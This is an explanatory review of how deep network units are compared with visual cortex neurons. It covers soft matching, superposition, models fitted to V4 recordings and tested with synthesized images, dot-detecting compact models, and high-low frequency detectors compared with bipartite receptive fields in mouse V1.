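Let x be the input, W₁ the weights into the middle layer, and W₂ the weights from the middle layer to the output. The middle units' responses are h = W₁ x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with Q W₁ and W₂ with W₂ Q⁻¹ changes these responses to Q h but leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

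Suppose that one middle unit responds only to curves, with response a, and another responds only to corners, with response b. The output is 3a + 2b. If the first unit instead responds with a + b, the second stays the same, and the output weights become 3 and −1, the output is 3(a + b) − b = 3a + 2b. The network's output is the same for every input, but it no longer has a unit that responds more to curves than to corners.

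Braun and colleagues found so much freedom of this kind that they could choose weights that made the middle layer's responses, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The network still performed its task perfectly. Two networks with identical middle layers can also use them to compute different things.

They then looked for conditions that would remove this freedom. Resistance to noise in the weights removes it, because it favours solutions with small weights and responses. In such solutions, the training data alone determine which inputs have similar representations. Simulations of networks with rectification or similar steps gave results in line with this. Good performance on new inputs and resistance to noise in the input don't remove the freedom.

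This adds a condition to the contravariance principle, Cao and Yamins's proposal that systems which can do a hard task will be alike. Doing the task may not be enough to make two systems represent images similarly, but doing it with unreliable connections might be. The brain's connections probably are unreliable, so there is some reason to expect its populations of neurons to resemble a network's layers.

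However, even the most constrained solutions fix only the distances between the layer's responses to different images. Rotating the responses changes how each preference is spread over the units but keeps those distances the same. Rectified units have less freedom, because a rotation could require negative values. This analysis therefore gives more reason to expect a network and a brain to share a similarity structure than to share a curve-selective unit.

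### Matching single units to single neurons

Single units predict some neurons fairly well. In the preliminary report *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, Arend, Han and colleagues (2018) searched 14 networks for the unit that correlated best with each of 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. In the network NASNet-large, the median correlation was 0.62 for V4 and 0.43 for IT. Networks that classified photographs better tended to contain better matches.

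A classifier trained on the matched units also identified an object's category from the real IT responses 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The matched units therefore captured some of the population's information about categories, in addition to the responses of individual sites.

The median correlations are probably too high, because Arend and colleagues chose and scored the units on the same 2,560 images. Larger networks also provide more units to search. They tested separate images for one network and concluded that they had used enough images, but they acknowledge that the overall results could change. Each site may have contained up to three neurons, so a unit that matches a site doesn't necessarily match a single neuron.

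Picking the best unit for each neuron allows the same unit to serve many times. Strict one-to-one matching would prevent that, but it requires equal numbers of units and neurons. Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams developed soft matching to get around this. Each unit has an equal share of matching to give, each neuron has an equal share to receive, and the method divides the shares to make the total correlation as large as possible:

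score = max over P of Σ Σ Pᵢⱼ · corr(unit i, neuron j)

Pᵢⱼ is the weight on the match between unit i and neuron j. With two units and three neurons, the weights sum to 1/2 for each unit and 1/3 for each neuron. Suppose unit 1 has correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 with the three neurons, and unit 2 has correlations of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The best matching pairs unit 1 with neuron 1 and unit 2 with neuron 3, and splits neuron 2's weight equally between the two units. The score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.77. Unlike regression, soft matching can't reproduce a neuron's preference by combining several units that lack it, so it is closer to a test of whether selective units have selective counterparts.

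In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), including Cao and Yamins, consider one-to-one pairing of units with neurons too strict. They want to compare networks with brains by the same rules that relate one animal's brain to another's. They define these rules as the strictest set of transformations that predicts one animal from another as accurately as possible. People can differ by as much as a factor of two in their number of cortical neurons, so one-to-one pairing is unlikely to be the right rule. They also recommend predicting in both directions, because a network that predicts every neuron might still contain a great deal that the neurons can't predict.

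To test different rules, the researchers trained several copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights and treated the copies as if they were animals. Soft matching found only weak similarity between the same layer in different copies. It even rated the second layer as more similar to the fourth than to the third. If two networks with the same design and kind of training don't match well unit for unit, there is little reason to expect each of their units, including a selective one, to have a counterpart in a monkey.

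More surprisingly, regression did only moderately well in the middle layers. Thobani and colleagues traced this to the step after each weighted sum, where these networks used a smooth form of rectification that turns negative values into small positive ones. The copies were close to weighted sums of one another before this step but not after it, because the step compresses differences between negative inputs much more than differences between positive ones. For example, inputs of 1 and 4 become about 1.3 and 4.0, but inputs of −1 and −4 become about 0.31 and 0.02.

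Thobani and colleagues therefore devised a transformation that undoes this step, takes a weighted sum and then applies the step again. It predicted one copy from another much better than plain regression did and was also better at telling different layers apart. They report that the same approach both predicts accurately and distinguishes mechanisms in recordings from mice and brain scans of people, although many researchers had assumed that improving one would worsen the other.

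Units may also match poorly because a single unit can respond to several unrelated features, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. This allows a network to represent more features than it has units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that sharing units among features can make two systems look different even when they represent the same features.

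Suppose each unit in one system responds to a single feature, and a unit in another system responds equally to three. If the features are independent, the best possible correlation between that unit and any unit in the first system is 1/√3, or 0.58. With n features in the mixture, the limit is 1/√n. The best correlation is also below 1 if both systems mix features in pairs but pair them differently.

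Longon and colleagues tested this on pairs of tiny networks that had learned to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 units. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger number of components, only a few of which are active at a time. In the networks with 16 and 32 units, soft matching was much higher between the components than between the original units. It was lower in those with 8, perhaps because the two networks in each pair had learned different features. The components also had higher soft-matching scores than the original units between the deep layers of networks trained on ImageNet, and they predicted human brain scans better in regressions.

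Given these results, failing to find a unit that matches a feature is weaker evidence against that feature. A network could represent curvature with several units that each also respond to something else, and no single unit would look like a curvature-selective neuron. But the results don't strengthen the case for selective neurons, because a separated component is a pattern across many units. Finding one for curvature would support the claim that a population represents curvature, but would leave open whether any one neuron prefers it. Karantzas and colleagues found that different features raise and lower the firing of the same V4 neuron, which suggests that individual neurons may not separate features either.

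### How to read the scores now

Reported scores for V4 vary widely. Yamins and colleagues' network predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance, while the best of Cadena and colleagues' 23 networks predicted 12.5%. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, from 2023, reports a noise-corrected correlation of 0.95 for V4, which corresponds to roughly 90% of the variance.

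Cadena and colleagues attribute much of their low score to the experiment, so the sevenfold difference in scores doesn't mean that one network models V4 seven times better than another. They showed photographs without a blank screen in between, so a neuron's response to one photograph could depend on the one before, and the networks had no way to predict this effect. Scores are therefore much more informative for comparing models on the same recordings than for measuring how close any model is to being right.

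Training networks to name objects also looks less essential than it did in 2014. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) used regression to compare human brain scans with DINOv3, a family of non-convolutional networks that learn from unlabelled images. The average correlation across the small blocks of tissue in the scans was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after, with a best value of 0.45. Larger networks scored slightly higher, as did networks trained on everyday photographs rather than satellite or microscope images. Good predictions thus seem to depend on learning from many suitable images, and several kinds of network and training can produce them.

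In many studies, early layers predict V1 best and later ones predict V4 and IT, but this order may also be weaker evidence than it seems that the brain builds up its features in the same sequence. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained two kinds of network directly on scans of human V1 to V4. A network with a single branch, which learned to predict all four areas jointly, developed a hierarchy, but a network with several branches, which learned to predict each area separately, did not, so accurate prediction doesn't require a hierarchy.

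Regression could still help answer whether neurons are selective if researchers combined it with controlled stimuli. They could fit the weights for a V4 neuron using photographs, then use the fitted sum to predict the neuron's responses to Kim and colleagues' outlines filled with different textures. The real neurons mostly kept their preferred outline when the texture changed. If the predicted responses changed with the texture, the layer's good score on photographs would be coming from the wrong features.

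## Dots: models fitted to V4 recordings and tested with synthesized images

A model that predicts responses to photographs well may still rely on the wrong features. A harder test is to synthesize the image that the model predicts will drive a neuron most strongly, then show it to the animal. If the model relies on the wrong features, the image will probably contain them, and the neuron will respond weakly.

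Researchers usually do this with a fitted model, which is trained at least partly on recordings of the neurons. Unlike AlexNet, a model fitted to a V4 neuron would be different if the neuron had responded differently.

### From recording to synthesized image

The full procedure is a loop:

1. **Record.** Researchers show an animal thousands of images and count each neuron's spikes after each one.
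2. **Fit.** A training procedure adjusts a model until its output for each image is close to the neuron's response.
3. **Synthesize.** A program starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the model's output.
4. **Show.** In a later session, the researchers show the animal the finished image, mixed in with ordinary photographs.
5. **Compare.** They check the measured response against the model's prediction. They can then add the new responses to the data and start again.

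At each step of the synthesis, the program changes the image according to the rule

x_new = x + η · ∇f(x)

Here x is the list of pixel values and f(x) is the model's output. The gradient, ∇f(x), gives the rate at which the output changes as each pixel gets brighter, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose brightening one pixel by one unit would raise the output by 3, and brightening another would lower it by 2. With η = 10, the first pixel becomes 30 units brighter and the second 20 units darker. The program then recalculates the gradient, because the effect of each pixel depends on the others. Researchers also smooth the image as it develops, to keep it from becoming too unlike a photograph.

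### Early work in V4

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used regression to predict the responses of monkey V4 neurons from a network trained on images. They then used the fitted model to synthesize images, which made V4 sites fire faster than ordinary images had. Karantzas and colleagues cite this study as one of several in which living neurons responded strongly to images selected by a fitted model.

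A year earlier, Abbasi-Asl, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The DeepTune framework for modeling and characterizing neurons in visual cortex*, had completed only the first three steps. They fitted 18 models to each of 71 V4 neurons, using existing recordings from two macaques. Each model used the second, third or fourth layer of AlexNet, GoogLeNet or VGG, and one of two kinds of regression. All 18 models' predictions had average correlations above 0.42 with the neurons' responses to new photographs, compared with 0.33 for a model with V1-like filters.

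Abbasi-Asl and colleagues fitted 18 models to each neuron because an image synthesized from only one might reflect a quirk of that network. They therefore also synthesized a consensus image for each neuron, which kept the patterns that the models had in common. One neuron's consensus image contained a curved pattern with edges at roughly a right angle. The images also suggested that nearly half of the neurons had strong suppressive tuning, meaning that particular patterns lowered their firing.

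Agreement among 18 models makes it somewhat less likely that a result reflects the quirks of one model. But the models could share a mistake, because all three networks were trained to classify the same collection of photographs and all 18 models were fitted to the same recordings. The only way to detect such a mistake is to show the synthesized images to the neurons, which Abbasi-Asl and colleagues left to future experiments.

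### Choosing images and fitting a large model

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), Cowley, Stan and colleagues completed the loop many times and then examined how the fitted models worked. Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes the V4 experiments in detail.

The recordings came from three monkeys, each with a grid of 96 electrodes in V4. The 44 training sessions each covered about 50 neurons and 2,000 images, for a total of about 78,000 different images. Some of the "neurons" were probably several cells that one electrode picked up together.

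Random photographs waste recording time if the model can already predict the responses to them. Cowley and colleagues' model was an ensemble of 25 networks that had started from different random weights. To choose some of the images for the next session, the researchers searched 500,000 photographs for those on which the networks disagreed most. If all 25 predict about 20 spikes for a photograph, the neuron's response will probably add little, but if some predict 5 and others 35, the response will show which are closer.

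They also used "gaudy" images, made by setting each colour value in a photograph to its maximum if it is above the photograph's average and to zero otherwise. The resulting images have only eight colours and very sharp edges. Models trained on gaudy images and images chosen for disagreement predicted responses to ordinary photographs better than models trained on the same number of random photographs.

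The ensemble did not learn everything from the recordings. Each image first passed through the early and middle layers of ResNet50, a network trained to name objects, and the 25 smaller networks learned to convert the result into V4 responses. This table compares the ensemble with other models on new photographs:

| Model | What the recordings trained | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
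| ResNet50 with random weights | A weighted sum for each neuron | 13% |
| ResNet50 trained to name objects | A weighted sum for each neuron | 45% |
| Ensemble | 25 networks on top of ResNet50 | 60% |

Bashivan and colleagues had reported 89% for an image-trained network, which is higher than the ensemble's figure. But when Cowley and colleagues re-analysed those 2019 recordings with a less biased correction for noise, ResNet50 predicted only 60%. They attribute most of the remaining gap between the two laboratories to the 2019 study's stricter rules about which neurons to keep.

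In the re-analysis, the ensemble predicted 62% on the 2019 neurons, which it had not been trained on. This was hardly better than ResNet50. Cowley and colleagues had tested it with new images, but they recorded through the same implanted electrodes as in the training sessions, probably from some of the same neurons. The ensemble's large advantage in those tests therefore seems to depend on its having been trained with those particular groups of neurons.

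### Compressing the model

The ensemble has 60 million parameters, so nobody could follow how it gets from an image to a response. Cowley told Michigan Public (2026) that the aim was to compress "these big clunky models". *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2020) had also proposed compression earlier, because models with hundreds of filters were too hard to interpret.

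Training a small network directly on the recordings didn't work. With so few images to learn from, it predicted only 11% of the explainable variance. Cowley and colleagues used two other techniques instead:

- **Distillation.** They ran 12 million photographs through the ensemble and trained a five-layer network to reproduce its predictions for one neuron. The small network thus had 12 million examples to learn from, although they came from a model and not from the neuron.
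- **Pruning.** They removed the filters that contributed least to each layer's output and then retrained what was left.

The result was a separate compact model for each of 219 neurons. A typical compact model had about 12,000 parameters and 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 filters in the ensemble. The compact models predicted 55% of the explainable variance, slightly less than the ensemble but more than ResNet50.

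### Testing the compact models on neurons

The researchers then used the compact models to choose or create images for 78 neurons in two of the monkeys. The results were:

| Image | Compared with | Change in average response |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 500,000 photographs, according to the model | Random photographs | +137% |
| Image synthesized from noise | Random photographs | +153% |
| Photograph altered slightly to raise the response | The unaltered photograph | +84% |
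| Photograph altered slightly to lower the response | The unaltered photograph | −33% |

The slight alterations changed pixels by an average of about 4% of the full range, so the altered photographs looked much like the originals. Most of the countless possible changes of that size would presumably have hardly affected the neuron.

In another test, the researchers took photographs that drove a neuron strongly and blurred the patches that the model predicted were important. This reduced the neuron's response by 46%, while blurring the same amount of the image in random places reduced it by only 4%. The models therefore predicted which parts of an image mattered, as well as how strongly a neuron would respond to the whole image.

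The synthesized images did less well than the table suggests. On average, the models predicted that these images would produce 112 more spikes a second than the best photographs, but the neurons' responses to the two did not differ significantly. The synthesis had found images outside the range on which the models were accurate. This also affects how to read the 2019 result, because whether a synthesized image beats natural ones may depend on how many natural images the researchers have searched.

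The electrodes may also have shifted between sessions, so the researchers couldn't be sure they were recording from the same neurons. They paired each neuron in the new session with the compact model that best predicted its responses, leaving out the test images to keep the comparison fair. A successful test therefore shows that the model describes a neuron in that part of V4, but not necessarily the neuron it was fitted to.

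### Shared filters and a consolidation step

Most compact models had about 50 filters in each of the first three layers but only five to ten in each of the last two. Cowley and colleagues call this sharp reduction the consolidation step. It also appeared when they pruned the layers in the opposite order, although the models then kept about 100 more filters.

The models had similar early filters but different later ones. To test how much the models could share, the researchers built one model for all 219 neurons, with the first three layers shared. Ten filters in each shared layer were enough to predict the neurons better than a weighted sum of ResNet50's units, and using more than about 50 helped little. Fixed random early filters did worse.

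A neuron that responds to dots and one that responds to a texture could therefore receive much the same signals from V1 and V2 and combine them differently, without needing separate circuits in those areas.

### How one model detects dots

To see what happens at the consolidation step, Cowley and colleagues analyzed the internal workings of a model whose most effective images were full of dots. The model responded most to three or four small dots, and its response changed little when their positions changed.

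The model's important computation for detecting dots took place in its third layer. Four filters there each responded to one of the four "corners" of a dot, the curved pieces at the upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right. Two more filters responded to long edges and had an inhibitory effect. The model added the outputs of these filters at each position and set any negative total to zero. It had no filter with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, which would be the obvious design for a dot detector.

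With invented numbers, the computation goes like this:

- **Small dot.** The four corners are so close together that their signals land in the same place. Each contributes 3, for a total of 12. There is little long edge, so inhibition removes only 1, leaving 11.
- **Large dot.** The corner signals are just as strong but land in four different places, with 3 in each. Long edges now remove 2 from each place, leaving 1. The total is 4.
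- **Tiny dot.** The signals land together but are weak, at 0.5 each, so the total is only 2.

The researchers checked this account by ablating filters and measuring how much the preference for a particular dot size changed:

DSI = Σ (a − b)² / Σ b²

For each dot size, b is the intact model's response minus its average response over all sizes, and a is the same quantity after ablation. Suppose the intact model's responses to tiny, small and large dots are 2, 8 and 2. Their average is 4, so b is −2, 4 and −2. If ablation makes every response 4, every a is zero and the dot size invariance index (DSI) is 1, meaning the model no longer prefers any dot size. If ablation only adds 3 to every response, a equals b and the index is 0.

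Ablating one filter in the fourth layer gave an index close to 1, but no single filter in the third layer had a strong effect. The researchers could ablate about 40 of the 54 third-layer filters together without much change. Of the dozen or so that mattered, six carried out the computation described above, and the others seemed redundant or had weaker effects.

The preference for several dots arose later in the model, from the size of the region the dots covered. The final stage responded to the outline of this region. With one dot, the outline was too small, so excitation and inhibition cancelled, while with many dots it extended beyond the model's receptive field.

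### Dots shown to V4 neurons

To find out whether V4 itself contains dot-selective neurons, Cowley and colleagues picked five other models that resembled dot detectors. They then measured how the five neurons that best matched these models responded to dots in various positions, sizes and numbers. The neurons preferred particular positions, sizes and numbers of dots. Three responded most to the tiniest dots and two to slightly larger ones. Two preferred a single dot, one preferred a pair, and two preferred three or more. The researchers describe no control for total dot area, so the preferences for number aren't good evidence that these neurons respond to number as such.

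The recordings show that some V4 neurons respond selectively to dots, but not that those neurons combine signals from corners and long edges. Nobody recorded the neurons' inputs, and the neuron whose model the researchers took apart was not one of the five and was in another animal. The published paper calls the mechanism a "testable circuit hypothesis". If the hypothesis is right, anatomists should find V1 or V2 neurons that send signals, directly or indirectly, to several V4 neurons with different preferences.

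Cowley told Michigan Public that V4 neurons "encode colors and textures and curves and very complicated proto-objects." The experiments are good evidence that V4 neurons are selective for such things. They didn't test whether IT or any later stage uses the signals, so they don't show encoding in the stronger sense.

Cowley and colleagues also report that models of V1 and IT can be strongly compressed, and conclude that this compressibility reflects a general computational principle of the visual cortex. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) independently support the V1 result in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*. They recorded more than 29,000 neurons in mouse V1 and found that models with two convolutional layers could predict over 70% of the variance in the neurons' responses. The second layer could be small if each neuron had its own model, and models of monkey V1 neurons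 could be simplified in a similar way.

### Features that lower a neuron's firing

An image that drives a neuron as strongly as possible shows only one end of its response range. Karantzas and colleagues searched for both ends using fitted models, which they call digital twins. They found that many V1 and V4 neurons are excited by one feature and suppressed by another, a pairing they named dual-feature selectivity.

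Most of the evidence comes from the models, but the researchers also checked it against recordings not used for fitting. For each neuron, they took the photographs that the model predicted would produce the highest and lowest responses. In neurons with a high baseline rate and graded responses, the first photograph produced a high response and the second usually reduced firing below baseline. In neurons that were nearly silent for most images, the model could predict the high response but not the low one, because there was little firing to suppress.

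Karantzas and colleagues then measured how similar each of about 200,000 computer-generated scenes was to a neuron's most and least effective images. For V4 neurons with graded responses, these two similarities explained 23% of the variance in the model's predictions, compared with 4% for similarity to random images. Both features contribute, but most of the variation remains unexplained. They haven't identified which properties of the least effective images suppress the neurons, or which circuit produces the suppression.

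Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, tested suppression in V4 more directly. For each neuron, they used a fitted model to pick the ten photographs with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest from a set of 500,000, then showed these to monkeys. For a typical neuron, the photographs with the highest predictions produced a stronger response than 98.5% of random ones, while those with the lowest produced a stronger response than only 5.5%. The photographs with the lowest predictions also reduced firing below its rate for a blank grey screen, so they suppressed the neuron rather than merely lacking features that excite it.

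Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes a second to a blank screen, 40 to a curved contour and 5 to a striped texture. Calling it a curve detector leaves out the fact that stripes suppress it. A rate of 20 could mean that neither feature is present, or that both are and their effects cancel. A rate of 5 is also informative because it suggests that stripes are present, but a tuning curve for curvature would not show this.

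The suppressing feature is also hard to guess from the preferred one. Gondur and colleagues found that two neurons with similar preferred features in their V4 models usually had different suppressing ones. They did not find the kind of relationship one might expect in V1, where a neuron that prefers vertical lines would be suppressed by horizontal ones. In another experiment, people judged which of two images would produce the larger response in a V4 model. Seeing examples of both preferred and suppressing images first helped them, but seeing only preferred images was hardly better than seeing none.

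Most units in image-trained networks have no second feature of this kind, because rectification turns every negative value into zero. Gondur and colleagues measured the difference with skewness, which is near 0 when responses extend about equally far above and below the mean and near 2 when most are low and a few are very high. The median skewness was 0.87 for V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet50 and 4.43 for units in a late layer. A unit could therefore match a V4 neuron's preferred feature perfectly without showing what suppresses the neuron.

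### Right about responses, wrong about mechanism

Even a model that passed all these tests could compute its output differently from the brain. Cowley and colleagues' compact models have no feedback and no connections within a layer, although Kim and colleagues' recordings suggest that V4 may need such connections for its texture tuning. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could add other mechanisms, which might make the models even smaller. The compact models also learned to copy an ensemble that relied on ResNet50, so some of their filters could reflect that network's solution rather than the monkey's.

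Accurate prediction of V4 responses is poor evidence that a model's units respond like neurons. Gondur and colleagues predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of ResNet50's units, before and after rectification. Before rectification, the units can take negative values, which is closer to neurons' two-sided responses. But the predictions were better after rectification, which makes the units one-sided. They argue that one-sided units are easier to combine, because the sum can pair a preferred feature from one unit with a suppressing feature from another.

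The tests with synthesized and altered images are strong evidence about selectivity, because a model that had the neuron's preferences wrong would be unlikely to find images that drove the neuron so well. But the tests still can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same responses. Any other model with the same outputs would have chosen the same images, so the likelihood ratio between such mechanisms is 1.

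For example, a V4 neuron might prefer small dots because it adds up signals from many earlier neurons, each excited by a small spot and inhibited by its surroundings. That neuron would also respond less to large dots and keep responding when a dot's position changed. Showing it more dots might never distinguish this explanation from the one based on corners and edges.

A thin ring the size of the preferred dot might distinguish the two accounts, because it keeps the four curved corners but leaves the centre empty. A neuron that detects the corners should respond to the ring more strongly than one that detects a filled spot. Physiologists could also silence the neuron's inputs. If the compact model is right, silencing inputs that respond to long edges should make the neuron respond more to large dots, and silencing those that respond to corners should weaken its response to small ones. Such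 specific predictions can be drawn from the compact model because it is small, but they would have been very hard to extract from the ensemble's 60 million parameters.

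## High-low frequency detectors: found in a network, then in mouse cortex

Physiologists knew about curvature tuning, texture sensitivity and face-selective neurons before anyone looked for them in a network. But researchers found high-low frequency detectors first in an image-trained network, by 2020, and a different group reported neurons that resemble them in mouse V1 a few years later.

"Frequency" here means spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in a given width of the image. Feathers have a lot of high-frequency detail, while an out-of-focus background has mostly low frequencies.

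### Fifteen units in InceptionV1

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found 15 units in an early layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and a coarse or smooth pattern on the other. Nobody had expected these units, though curve-selective units had been easy to anticipate.

They identified the units in three ways:

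- **Synthesized images.** The images that drove each unit most strongly had fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. When the researchers asked for a batch of images that differed from one another, this contrast remained, so the units probably have no second, unrelated preference.
- **Photographs.** One unit responded strongly to a microphone's latticework and a hummingbird's head feathers against blurred backgrounds. It also responded to the text of a watermark, and to the place where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen. A change in frequency was enough, even without the edge of an object.
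- **Tuning curves.** The researchers drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, then varied the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees. Unlike a line, one of these patterns changes when it is turned halfway round, because its fine and coarse sides swap places.

### How the network builds and uses the detectors

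All 15 units take their main input from the same two groups of units in earlier layers. One group responds to fine texture and the other to coarse patterns. To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues split each detector's weights into two parts:

wᵢ(p) ≈ hᵢ · H(p) + lᵢ · L(p)

Here wᵢ(p) is the detector's weight for earlier unit i at position p. The nonnegative numbers hᵢ and lᵢ measure how strongly that unit belongs to the fine and coarse groups. H(p) and L(p) map where each group excites the detector (positive values) or inhibits it (negative values). Where one map was positive, the other was generally negative.

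Suppose an image has feathers on the left and blurred sky on the right. Using invented numbers, the fine group responds with 5 on the left and 1 on the right, and the coarse group with 1 on the left and 4 on the right. A detector for fine detail on the left computes (5 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 7. If the image is flipped, the sum is −7, which rectification turns into zero. If feathers fill the whole receptive field, both differences are zero and the detector doesn't respond.

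InceptionV1 passes signals between these layers through a small number of intermediate units, which may have made the two groups easier to separate. But Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

In the next layer, eight of the 20 units with the strongest connections from the detectors help to detect boundaries. These units often respond in much the same way whichever side has the finer detail, which would help to find a sharp object in front of a blurred background, or the reverse. However, the researchers inferred this role from the weights and did not ablate the detectors, so it is unclear how much the network's accuracy depends on them.

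They also found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, always about 30% of the way through the layers. A version of AlexNet trained on scenes instead of objects had some possible examples.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an earlier essay, had introduced the detectors and used them to support the broader proposal that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which it called universality. It described the evidence as anecdotal. All the networks had learned from photographs, and photographers often blur the background on purpose. The detectors could recur because of how people take photographs rather than because any good visual system needs them. Neither publication reports a search for the detectors in an untrained network.

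Olah and colleagues also speculated that brains might learn the same features. They wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if a network predicted an unknown feature that biologists then found. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied how much an image can change while still driving a neuron strongly. They used the same loop of recording, fitting and synthesis that others had used in monkey V4. Neurons in these mice glowed more brightly when active, so a microscope could record thousands at once.

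The mice viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs. The fitted models' predictions had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 with the responses of 33,714 neurons in 14 mice. Ding and colleagues trained these models only on the recordings, so any resemblance to InceptionV1 can't come from a network already trained on images, as it could in Cowley and colleagues' compact models of V4.

For each neuron, the researchers synthesized the most effective image and then 20 "varied exciting inputs", which had to work nearly as well while differing as much as possible. The program minimised

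(1/20) · Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ / r_best, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r_best is the predicted response to the most effective image, and d is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. An image that reaches 80% of the best response adds a penalty of 0.05 to the sum, and one that reaches 90% adds nothing. The last term rewards a larger difference between the two most similar images, and λ sets the size of the reward.

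The 20 images were nearly identical for a simulated simple cell and showed the same stripes in shifted positions for a simulated complex cell. Some mouse neurons behaved like one or the other. For many others, all 20 images had the same pattern in one part of the receptive field, but in the other part they looked like pieces cut from different places on one sheet of patterned cloth. Ding and colleagues call this new property bipartite invariance.

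To test this description, they built new images for each neuron. Some combined a fixed part, copied from the neuron's most effective image, with random pieces of a texture. Others filled the entire receptive field with texture. They then showed the images to the mice:

| Images | Compared with | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 varied images | The most effective image | 75% (the model predicted 85%) |
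| Most effective image, altered at random | The varied images | 55% |
| Photograph patches similar to the most effective image | The varied images | 63% |
| Fixed part plus pieces of texture | The varied images | 86% |
| Texture throughout | The varied images | 31% |

The randomly altered images and the photograph patches were closer to the most effective image than any of the varied images, but the neurons responded less strongly to them. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of change, rather than any change that is small enough. The last two rows are good evidence for the two-part description, because a neuron that tolerated shifts everywhere should have responded well to texture throughout.

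Masking the textured part of the most effective image reduced the response to 33%, while masking the fixed part reduced it to 74%.

A classifier using V1 activity identified which of two varied images a mouse was viewing with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence that the mice could distinguish the varied images despite their poor eyesight. Electrode recordings from 364 V1 neurons gave results similar to the microscope's, which makes it less likely that neurons seemed to have two preferences only because the microscope had merged signals from neighbouring cells.

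The mouse neurons' tolerance for different images varied continuously, with simulated simple and complex cells at the two extremes. The University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026) nevertheless describes "newly discovered nerve cells", which suggests a separate type of cell.

### Object boundaries and wiring

The resemblance to InceptionV1 also depends on which part preferred higher frequencies. In about 77% of 1,200 neurons from six mice, the shiftable part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part, and in only 5% it preferred lower ones.

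Ding and colleagues suspected that such neurons help to find the boundaries of objects. They ran more than a million patches of bird photographs, with the birds' outlines marked, through the fitted models. For 51% of neurons, the division between the two parts matched the bird's outline better in the patches predicted to activate the neuron most than in random patches, and for 5% it matched worse.

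They then replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes, keeping the outlines. They used four equally large sets of images. One had uniform stripes and no boundary, and in the other three the stripes on either side of the boundary differed in frequency, orientation or both. The most effective image contained a boundary for 99.1% of neurons, but so did three-quarters of all the images. A more informative result is that 77.5% of neurons responded most to an image with a difference in frequency, compared with the 50% expected if the sets had been equally effective. For orientation, the figure was 59.9%.

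Ding and colleagues ran all the boundary tests in the fitted models. In the press release, Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The experiments in living mice support this for the synthesized images, but the researchers did not show the mice the striped birds or test whether mice use these neurons to find objects.

Ding and colleagues also examined wiring in the MICrONS dataset, which combines the responses of more than 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex with an electron-microscope reconstruction of their connections. They could use 19 neurons whose outgoing connections had been traced, which formed 706 connected pairs with other V1 neurons. They compared these with 18,162 pairs that passed close enough to connect but did not.

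They scored each neuron's tolerance on a scale where an ideal simple cell gets 0 and an ideal complex cell gets 1. The receiving neuron scored higher than the sending one by an average of 0.16 in connected pairs and 0.14 in unconnected ones (p = 0.04). Less tolerant neurons also made more connections per unit of distance they ran alongside other neurons. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that tolerant neurons combine signals from less tolerant ones, but the difference is small and all the connections start from 19 neurons.

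The analysis also doesn't show how a two-part receptive field arises. Schubert and colleagues could read the fine and coarse inputs from the network's weights, but Ding and colleagues would need to trace many inputs to the same mouse neuron to do something similar.

### Prediction or later resemblance

The published accounts suggest that the researchers noticed the resemblance afterwards. Their earliest report, the conference abstract *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022), described neurons that tolerated shifts in only part of the receptive field, but mentioned neither a difference in frequency nor the network detectors. The abstract of their first preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), added boundaries defined by frequency but did not mention the detectors. In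 the 2026 paper, the detectors appear only in the discussion, where the researchers explain that their own synthesized images led them to test frequency.

Ding and colleagues adapted their technique for synthesizing varied images from a 2018 study of invariance in artificial networks. The technique gave them a way to search, but no hint about what they would find.

The order of discovery matters for the same reason as the number of units in a search, because with many features to choose from, one may well match by chance. Suppose researchers have described 20 kinds of unit, and each has a 0.5 chance of resembling a newly discovered neuron if networks and brains share features and a 0.1 chance if they don't (these numbers are invented). At least one resemblance is then only about 1.1 times as likely if features are shared as if they aren't. If the researchers had named a single kind in advance,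 a resemblance to it would be 5 times as likely.

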